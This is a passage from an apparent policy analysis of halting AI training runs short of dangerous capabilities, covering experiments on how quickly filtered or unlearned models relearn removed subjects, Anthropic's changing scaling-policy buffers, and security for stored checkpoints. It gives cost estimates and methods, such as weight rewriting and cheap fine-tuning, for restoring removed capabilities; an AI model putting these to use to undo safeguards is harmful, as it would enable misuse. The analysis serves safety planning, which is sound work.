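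Their largest filtered model showed what they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine. This means an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text equally well, as measured by loss. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

The exact multiple is uncertain. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so their largest run used roughly 900 times as much compute as their smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest run's compute would be smaller than their smallest model, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to come from extrapolating a trend.

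The 7,000-fold figure also does not measure how long an attacker would need to teach the model medicine. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. For the largest models, token filtering required 13 times as many tokens as RMU did, and document filtering required 1.5 times as many. A developer who quoted the 7,000-fold figure as the amount of training needed to add the missing capability would greatly overstate the protection, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has grammar, general science and much else that medicine needs.

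### The cost of teaching the missing subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by adding one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical text every 50 steps of pretraining. At about 1 billion weights, this raised the fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model's loss from 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone to 2.09 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 0.15 million. The advantage over filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. Even so, fine-tuning a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens would cost about two cents at the illustrative price.

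Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict protein sequences and were trained on data with viral proteins removed. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored the lost performance at every model size they tested. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, the fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79.

| Experiment | What fine-tuning had to restore | Fine-tuning needed | Share of pretraining |
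|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | Loss on medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Score on biology questions | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | Prediction of viral proteins | 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.25% to 0.4% |

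The shares differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because the measures differ. A model can probably lower its loss on medical papers a good deal by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer biology questions. In all four rows, teaching the missing subject took the equivalent of less than half a per cent of pretraining.

The experiments gave conflicting results for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that as models grow, the fine-tuning needed falls as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rises. One possible reason is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model size on the same amount of data. The difference between text and proteins may also matter. Until someone explains the conflict, extending either trend to a model with hundreds of billions of weights is guesswork.

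### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

A model that contains no information about a subject need not be slow to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using a model with a single weight as a counterexample.

The input X is either −1 or +1, the right answer is X itself, and the model outputs a × X, where a is the weight. The developer releases the model with a = 0. It then outputs 0 for every input, so its output carries no information about the right answer. The error is

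½(a − 1)²,

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is right every time. It recovers immediately because the input already contained the answer and the model lacked only the connection to its output.

In a second example, two models behave identically on release but differ in whether gradient descent can restore the capability. Each has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × X. If a = 0 and b = 1, one step of gradient descent is again enough to restore it. If both weights are 0, the error has no slope with respect to either weight, so gradient descent never changes them. This is no practical defence, because an attacker could set the weights by hand.

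In the same paper, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested the effect of timing by training a small language model on a fixed amount of material about a task, placed at different points in a longer run on general text. When this material came later in the run, the model tended to recover the task faster afterwards. For a halted run, this suggests checking when material on the dangerous subject appeared in training, as well as how much there was.

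They then rewrote the weights of the strictly filtered Deep Ignorance model in a form that left its outputs unchanged but made it learn faster, and fine-tuned it on most of the biology questions. It scored 69.3% on those questions, compared with 58.5% for the filtered model in its original form and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. When they rewrote the unfiltered model to learn more slowly, it recovered more slowly than the filtered model did. They concluded that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once an attacker can rewrite the weights.

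That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. On 100 questions kept out of the training, the faster filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. With so few questions, the gap could be real or due to chance. More importantly, an attacker would choose the fastest form of either model, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues did not report a faster form of the unfiltered one. The results also come from one short, simple kind of fine-tuning. They do show that step counts measured on a model's published form can overstate its resistance, which applies as much to a stopped checkpoint as to a filtered model.

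### The closest existing comparison

In a small experiment in the same paper, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and the task of telling world news from business news. They compared a model that had learned the task and was then made to unlearn it, a pretrained model they had never taught the task, and a model with random weights.

| Starting model | Steps to learn the task |
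|---|---|
| Pretrained, never taught the task | about 75 |
| Taught the task, then scrubbed | about 252 |
| Random weights | more than 1,000 |

The untaught model learned faster than the scrubbed one, whereas Deep Ignorance would suggest the opposite. General pretraining had probably built most of what the task needed, and scrubbing had made learning harder. Rewriting one scrubbed model's weights without changing its outputs cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. Much of its resistance could therefore be removed easily.

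The comparison was uneven because the untaught model had not learned to sort news at all. It scored 34% on two other news categories, while the scrubbed model, which was meant to keep those categories, scored 96%. Sorting news is also an easy task that needs few new facts. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that untaught knowledge is always harder to restore than removed knowledge.

### How far the evidence carries over to halted runs

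A stopped checkpoint, like a model whose dangerous knowledge was removed, already has many parts useful for the dangerous ability. If it was about to acquire that ability, the dormant mechanisms described earlier may need only a little strengthening. It may also have been trained on a lot of text about the dangerous subject before the stop. Either way, the distance d in the training formula could be short, and recovery could take as few steps as it does after unlearning.

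Relearning can push an unlearned model's weights back towards a state they recently occupied, but a stopped model was never in such a state. The design used by Xiao and colleagues would expose this difference. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts brings back much of the remaining fifth. A stopped model that had never read that fifth would gain little on it beyond what it could infer or guess.

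A stopped checkpoint resembles a filtered model if training ended before it reached certain papers or attack reports, because someone has to supply them. In that case, the amount of fine-tuning needed in filtering experiments is the better guide to how much the checkpoint would need. But a filtered model usually lacks the background to a subject as well as its dangerous details, because filters remove so many related documents. A stopped checkpoint has probably been trained on that background, so it should often learn the same missing facts faster than a filtered model.

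A halted model has not been trained against the dangerous ability, so it has no obstacles of the kind that slowed the scrubbed BERT model. But it may be weaker at everything. A filtered or unlearned model has usually had its full training, while a run halted halfway may lack the general reasoning that the dangerous task requires. In the ZGCM-1 results described earlier, the missing stage of general training had 14% as many tokens as the training before it, far more than any row in the table above.

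The evidence is also mostly about factual knowledge, so it applies least well to hacking. WMDP includes questions about computer security, but answering them falls far short of carrying out an attack. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For a model whose training was stopped to limit hacking, the success rates and trial runs of reinforcement learning discussed earlier are better evidence than any relearning experiment.

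The filtering results allow a rough estimate of what an attacker would spend to teach a model a single missing subject. Fine-tuning the earlier illustrative model with 100 billion weights would cost about $300 if it needed as many tokens as the Deep Ignorance models, or about $40,000 if it needed the same share of pretraining as the largest protein model. The attacker would also have to obtain the data. Both figures are based on much smaller models, so a developer should not assume that the actual cost would fall between them.

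Filtered models can learn their missing subject with little further training, even though they have never seen most of it. Stopping a run before the model reads particular documents therefore probably gives little protection against someone who has those documents. But a filtered model's resistance to learning the subject for 10,000 training steps is only weak evidence that a stopped checkpoint would also resist, because the checkpoint may already have read nearly everything relevant.

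### The experiment that would settle it

A direct comparison would start with a harmless ability that appears partway through pretraining, such as solving a certain kind of programming problem. Researchers would train one model on all the data and save checkpoints throughout, then train a second from the same starting weights with the relevant material filtered out. From these two runs they could prepare:

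- a halted model, taken from the first run shortly before the ability appears;
- an unlearned model, made by finishing the first run and then suppressing the ability until the score matches the halted model's;
- a filtered model, from the end of the second run;
- a model with random weights, to show how much general pretraining contributes.

The halted model would be weaker in general than the unlearned and filtered ones. To isolate the effect of that weakness, the researchers could finish training a copy of it on the filtered data. The copy would then have about as much general training as the other models, but would still not have seen the material filtered out of the later data. If it recovered much faster than the original halted model, general weakness was part of what had protected the original.

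All the models should then receive the same fine-tuning examples in the same order. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which only the starting checkpoint differs and the test comes after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 steps. It expresses recovery as

y = (p − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀),

where p is the probability the model now gives to the right answers, p₀ is the probability before fine-tuning, and p₁ is the probability in the model that had the full ability. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means complete recovery. Averaging y over the whole test rewards a model for recovering slowly as well as for recovering little.

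That procedure uses a single learning rate, so the researchers should also search for the best rate for each model and try rewriting the weights. They should repeat the comparison with the original material, paraphrases and loosely related text, because a stopped checkpoint might need the original documents less than a model trained on filtered data does. Testing on examples that share no facts with the fine-tuning set would show whether each model had recovered a general skill or memorised the fine-tuning examples.

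A small version would cost about $2,000, plus the fine-tuning. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $200 at the illustrative price. Each of five random seeds would need only two runs, because the halted model is a checkpoint saved during the first. At that size the ability would have to be simple, and the result might not hold for a frontier model.

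We found no published comparison that includes a halted run. The BERT-Tiny experiment didn't include a halted model. Snell and colleagues and Sun and Dredze fine-tuned earlier checkpoints, but didn't test unlearned or filtered models. A developer with saved checkpoints from an older model could make much of the missing comparison privately. It could take a checkpoint from just before an ability appeared, unlearn the same ability in the finished model, and see which of the two gains the ability first.

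## Choosing where to stop and how wide a margin to leave

A developer who has estimated how close a checkpoint is to a dangerous capability still has to decide where to stop training. Waiting until a test proves the model has the capability is too late, because training continues between tests, testers miss some of what a model can do, and other people keep finding cheap ways to improve models. Developers therefore try to leave a safety buffer between the level at which a test result counts as a warning and the capability threshold.

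The most detailed written procedure for this is no longer in force. Anthropic (2023) set it out in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for training and releasing models that might become dangerous. The policy gave figures for how often to test, how wide the buffer should be and how much additional training testers had to allow for. Anthropic dropped the last two figures in October 2024. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

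### The 2023 procedure

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its own models were then at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Each higher level required stronger security before the company could train or store a model at that level, and more safeguards before anyone could use it. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities called for stronger security than it had in place.

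Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to match what the old one would have achieved with 4 × 10²⁵, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic planned to work this out from measures such as the loss on a set of test documents.

Anthropic committed to testing for level 3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger early and aimed for a buffer of 6x, meaning that a model that had just triggered them would need six times its effective compute to reach the threshold. The buffer was wider than the fourfold test interval so that training could continue while the testers worked. Testers could start with a quick multiple-choice test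 and run the slow, thorough ones only if the model did well. They also had to fine-tune a partly trained model before testing it, because it had not yet gone through the later stages of training.

Anthropic wrote that, if everything went to plan, it would end up training models that had just triggered the tests but were still slightly below the real threshold, and would then pause, leaving a stopped checkpoint.

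### The 1% rule

Under the 2023 policy, a model counted as level 3 if it had a listed ability or could gain one through post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. Post-training included fine-tuning, prompting, tools and supporting software, and testers had to assume the best techniques known at the time. The rule applied at every stage of training. Anthropic reasoned that anyone could almost certainly train away a model's refusals for less than 1% of the training cost, so refusals did not affect the model's level.

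In the earlier example of a run with $10 million of pretraining, the limit would be $100,000, or 1%. That limit covers the fine-tuning in the filtering experiments described above, but not DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero, which cost nearly 4% as much as pretraining. If the dangerous ability had been a score of 75% on AIME, DeepSeek's base model could have counted as below the threshold, even though that one run took it past 75%.

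The limit also grows with the cost of the run. One per cent of a $1 billion run is $10 million, more than most criminal groups could spend, while 1% of a $1 million run is $10,000, which a hobbyist could afford. A fixed sum for each type of attacker would track the danger better. The rule also mentioned only post-training. A run halted with 0.5% of its pretraining left might need exactly that remaining pretraining to reach the dangerous capability, and on a strict reading the rule did not count it.

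### What Anthropic would do when a test triggered

If a test triggered and the stronger security was ready, Anthropic had only to activate it before training further. Otherwise the company had to pause training and investigate. The policy labelled the possible findings 2a to 2d:

- 2a: The test was too cautious, meaning that the buffer was wider than 6x and the model was not close to the next level. Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before it resumed training.
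- 2b: The model was close to the next level. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- 2c: The model had already passed the threshold during training. Anthropic would restrict access to the weights at once, and senior staff would decide what to do with them. The company would then review the failure and change its procedure, for instance by testing more often.
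- 2d: A model already in use was more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers, check existing uses for serious danger and add safeguards. It expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model.

The policy set no time limit on the pause after finding 2b, so the stopped checkpoint could sit in storage for months while the cost of finishing its training fell.

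Finding 2a was the weak point, because the company would be deciding that its own alarm was too sensitive just when the pause was hurting it most. Its board had to approve any policy change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. That would slow a convenient decision, but the company would still make it.

### The margin in numbers

Suppose the tests trigger once a run reaches 1 unit of effective compute, and the threshold lies at 6 units. In the worst case, the developer tests just before the run reaches 1 unit, finds nothing, and isn't due to test again until almost 4 units. If the developer halts as soon as that test triggers, the remaining margin is a factor of about 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

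Training that continues during the tests uses up part of this 1.5-fold margin. If the run uses compute at a steady rate and took 30 days to go from 1 unit to 4, it will reach 6 in another 20 days. A later version of Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for testing and a decision, which would be about ten days too long for this run.

Suppose the testers also left out post-training that improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Most of the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above 5, so this assumption is not extreme. Adding that post-training could make the checkpoint at 4 units perform like an unimproved model at 20, more than three times the threshold. Even a run halted exactly at 1 unit would have a margin of only 1.2.

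| Test after every | Margin left from a 6x buffer, at worst | Same, if tests missed a 5x gain | Rounds of tests per hundredfold scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 to 4 |
| 2x | 3 | 0.6 | 6 to 7 |
| 1.2x | 5 | 1.0 | about 25 |

A figure below 1 means the model could already be past the threshold. More frequent tests help, but even 25 rounds would only just make up for the missed gain. To keep a margin of 1.5 while testing at every 4x, the developer would need a buffer of 4 × 5 × 1.5 = 30, so it would have to stop at as little as a thirtieth of the threshold compute, which few companies would accept. Including the missing post-training in the tests is much less of a burden. Anthropic foresaw part of the problem and suggested that higher levels might need tests at every 2x, or a wider buffer to allow for the pace of improvement in post-training.

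The calculation also assumes that someone can say where the threshold lies. By the LLaMA 2 figures given earlier, 0.1 nats of loss corresponds to about 2.6x the compute, so a 6x compute buffer is only a little under 0.2 nats. A forecast that Snell and colleagues would count as successful could therefore be wrong by half the buffer.

Abilities that appear suddenly are harder still. A test of the dangerous ability itself may show nothing at 1 unit, so the early warning has to come from a substitute task, which has the problems described earlier.

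### Why Anthropic dropped the figures

The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy reviews the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

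Some of the tests had also lacked basic elicitation methods, which draw out a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The estimates from Davidson and colleagues given earlier suggest that either method can produce a larger gain than the whole 6x buffer covers. Those gains came from other models and tasks, and Anthropic judged that its tests were unlikely to have missed much. But if a developer leaves out such simple methods, choosing between a 4x and a 2x test interval makes little difference.

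Anthropic also admitted in the review that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, because the tighter schedule had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. This can be sensible if the tests improve enough. Suppose post-training methods improve by 4x a year. Three months of progress is then worth 1.4x and six months 2x, so the longer interval raises the margin needed by a factor of 1.4. If the extra time lets testers reduce what they miss from 3x to 2x, the margin needed falls by a factor of 1.5, which slightly outweighs the increase. If the tests get no better, the longer interval just uses up part of the company's margin.

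The second version of the policy took effect that month, without the 6x buffer or the 1% rule. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer a model needs. The company kept the fourfold test interval but replaced the buffer with a requirement that its staff make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold.

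Reversing the burden of proof was an improvement, because a developer who cannot measure the distance has to assume that there is none. But the chief executive and one designated officer judged whether a model was "sufficiently" far away, and outsiders can argue with a figure of 6x more easily than with such a judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

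### Allowing for theft and later improvement

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to leave headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, and improved it until it reached a threshold. The original buffer had covered this danger only loosely. The headroom rule is older than version 2.2, which changed only which insiders the security measures had to stop. Testers had to count techniques available to a moderately resourced group, but none that needed confidential information or a lot of specially built infrastructure. Anthropic conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

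A safety margin can disappear within months. Suppose a checkpoint is at 2 units and the threshold is at 6, so the margin is a factor of 3. A thief steals the weights three months after the test and spends six months improving them. If public methods again improve by 4x a year, nine months of progress is a factor of 4^0.75 ≈ 2.8, which uses up almost all of the margin.

A margin on a stored checkpoint therefore lasts only for a limited time. At that rate, a factor of 3 lasts about nine and a half months, and a checkpoint kept for two years would need a factor of 16. The margin needed also depends on who might steal the checkpoint. Anthropic's definition excludes a rival laboratory with good methods of its own, though such a laboratory may be the thief best able to finish a halted run.

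When a model was only just below a threshold, another rule let the responsible officer limit the next stretch of training to less than the usual 4x until the stronger security was ready. For a checkpoint at 4 units with the threshold at 6, a limit of 1.4x would end the stretch at 5.6. The officer "may choose" to set such a limit, so it was optional.

The other rule applied once a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide. Anthropic would then compare any model still in pretraining with that model, and pause training if the new one became equally capable, defined as having at least 1x the effective compute. It could resume once its security was good enough, even if the safeguards for releasing the model were not. Comparing against a known model avoids having to estimate where the threshold lies. But the rule included no buffer, and two models with equal effective compute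 can differ in a particular ability if their training data differ.

### The end of the unilateral promise

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, a complete rewrite that ended its commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, keeps the same approach. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. If one pauses while the others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

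Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

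"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, either by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or by contributing to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A model stopped just short of being able to help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground, so neither obligation to delay would apply, though Anthropic does promise to maintain its existing protections against such misuse. None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking.

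The test schedule has also changed. Version 3.4 contains no compute interval or numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or uses a sufficiently risky one internally. The reports only have to cover models in use, so they could omit a halted checkpoint in storage.

Calendar intervals between assessments become dangerous when progress accelerates. Anthropic illustrates a doubled pace of progress with effective compute growing 81x a year instead of 9x. In six months, effective compute would then grow 9x instead of 3x, exceeding the old 6x buffer. Version 2 avoided this by requiring a full assessment after six months or a 4x increase, whichever came first. The assumption of smooth progress has also weakened. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the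 limitations of its analysis of misaligned models that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic has since paused anyway. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In an October update to its safety roadmap, the company promised a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

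On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

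Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. The essay mentioned separate holds of that kind, and the two accounts may have conflated them with the six weeks. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models until its misuse filters improved, and had restricted its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

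A developer that expects its security to be late should delay the start of pretraining rather than pause partway through. Before pretraining begins, there is no partly trained model that needs guarding or could be stolen. A six-week pause in the middle of a run would leave a checkpoint that might need little more training to reach the dangerous capability.

### The critics' case

A promise to pause is most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing, but the new policy allows Anthropic to continue in that situation. In the 2023 version, Anthropic wrote that danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It reserved the right to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. Under version 3.4, the company may partly justify going ahead by citing the risk that competitors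 already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Outsiders can't easily check whether the conditions for a delay are met, since these depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models.

Some critics want far more than the old promise. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible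 and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Anthropic's reasoning is persuasive against an open-ended pause by one company but much weaker against a short one. A company could promise to halt for up to three months whenever a test triggers before its security is ready, and it would still be competitive afterwards. The events of 2026 suggest that developers can survive pauses of several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how much harm losing six weeks does.

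Amodei would prefer a law that binds everyone. Johnson reports that he favours blocking the training and release of new models until their safeguards are ready, rather than limiting the computing power spent on AI research, because such pauses reward companies for building safer technology. This would roughly restore Anthropic's 2023 promise, with a government body deciding when a pause is needed.

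### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI set their triggers

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The company defines capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and runs early-warning tests for them. Under the 2025 revisions, each set of tests has an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next round. The alert threshold therefore depends on the time between rounds. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

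The 2024 version aimed to test models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. At that spacing, the alert threshold must be set below a sixth of the critical level's effective compute to guarantee a warning before a model reaches that level, even if the tests miss nothing. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, but does not automatically stop training.

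The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets requirements at two levels of ability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This is a firmer instruction to stop than Google DeepMind's, but it applies when a model reaches the threshold and sets no numerical margin below it. In its 2026 slowdown, OpenAI acted on early evidence, before concluding that Astra was Critical. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's later move towards conditional commitments was therefore not unusual.

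### What a defensible margin must account for

The sources of error multiply, so a developer can estimate the buffer it needs as

B = S × E × M × U,

where S is the growth in effective compute between tests, E is the gain that the testers failed to draw out, M is the gain from later methods and U is the measurement error, all expressed as multiples of compute. With tests at every 2x, a missed gain of 1.5x, nine months of later progress worth 2.8x and an error of 2.6x, the buffer comes to about 22. These inputs are only illustrative, and multiplying the worst case for each is cautious, since they may not all occur together. A developer who chooses a smaller buffer should still be able to say which factor it has reduced, and how:

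- Spacing of tests: Count all the training that could happen before someone actually stops the run, including the days spent testing and deciding. Set the interval in compute as well as months, and use whichever limit comes first.
- Elicitation gap: Give a separate team a realistic attacker's budget, including reinforcement learning, and compare its best result with the official test. The difference is a minimum, because an attacker may find something that both teams missed.
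- Later methods: Decide how long the weights will exist and who might get them, then allow for progress over that whole period. Retest a stored checkpoint before the allowance runs out.
- Measurement error: Repeat the tests with different examples and settings, and check the procedure on an older model, as described earlier. If the alarm would have come late for that model, widen the buffer by at least the amount it missed.

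## Protecting, keeping or deleting the checkpoint

A developer who stops a training run before the model reaches a dangerous capability must still decide how securely to store the checkpoint. Ordinary security is enough for a checkpoint below the capability threshold if the developer considers only what the model can do now. But a thief could train it further, and if the developer takes that into account, the checkpoint may need as much security as the finished model.

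*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, similarly distinguishes a model's actual risk, which depends on its present safeguards, tools, training data and access, from its potential risk, which depends on what it could do if someone changed them. The article also warns that companies may never test some models they use only internally. The same could happen to a checkpoint that nobody plans to release.

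### Present or potential ability

The main argument for going by present ability is that strict security takes up staff and slows research. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that protecting its weights against most non-state attackers would occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. Keeping states out would also restrict everyone else's work. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, researchers would have to wait for approval before each experiment, could take little data out of it, and might discuss the results with fewer colleagues. The post adds that safety research may suffer most, because much of it consists of experimenting on the most capable model available. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk, warned that the extreme separation of information typical of secret government programmes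 would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

The argument for basing a checkpoint's security on its potential ability is that nobody can reverse a theft, and the thief can then train the model however they choose. But almost any model could become dangerous with enough training, so a developer using this rule needs some way to decide which checkpoints need stronger protection.

A developer can judge how much protection a checkpoint needs by comparing the cost of completing it with the resources of the people who would want the finished model. Suppose finishing the training would take $1 million and a team of specialists. If the main danger is that the finished model would help untrained individuals make a known biological weapon, most of those individuals could not complete the training. The checkpoint then needs somewhat less protection than the finished model, though a richer thief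 could complete it and pass it on. If the danger is that the finished model would automate AI research, the most likely thieves are rival laboratories and states. A million dollars would not deter them, so the checkpoint needs almost the same security as the finished model.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers and policymakers usually describe the security of model weights using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels according to which attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

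| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls and a record of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage, and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
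| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network and constant supervision of everyone with access |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It judged that no one could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

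The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading companies, has turned the highest security level, SL5, into a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

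The draft standard leaves a gap for stopped checkpoints. Its strictest rules apply to "covered models", which have passed a capability threshold chosen by the company. A checkpoint stopped just short of that threshold would not qualify unless the company set a lower threshold for security than for release. The standard also protects research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. A nearly finished checkpoint would help at least as much, so the next draft could reasonably protect it too.

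### What company policies promise

Most companies tie stronger security to more dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares 12 company policies and finds that 11 include measures to secure model weights.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the ASL-3 standard once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, or could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, which makes it similar to SL3. It excluded states that specifically target the company, along with about ten unusually well-resourced groups. From May 2025 it also excluded employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

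Anthropic justified that last change partly by arguing that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat a public model's safeguards than through theft. That reasoning does not apply to a stopped checkpoint, because nobody outside the company can use an unreleased model, which makes theft the main way for an outsider to misuse it. Employees with access to the weights are among those best placed to steal them.

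Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 at two thresholds, when models can replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons and when they can automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard itself. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and for automated research, ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

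Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest for models that could carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI's framework lists capabilities but doesn't specify RAND levels. It requires appropriate security controls during development for models at or above the High threshold, and its stricter rules for Critical models also cover any model "forecasted to reach" that level. That wording covers a paused run that OpenAI expects to resume. It applies less clearly to an abandoned run, because OpenAI would not expect that model to reach the Critical level, even though a thief might train it further.

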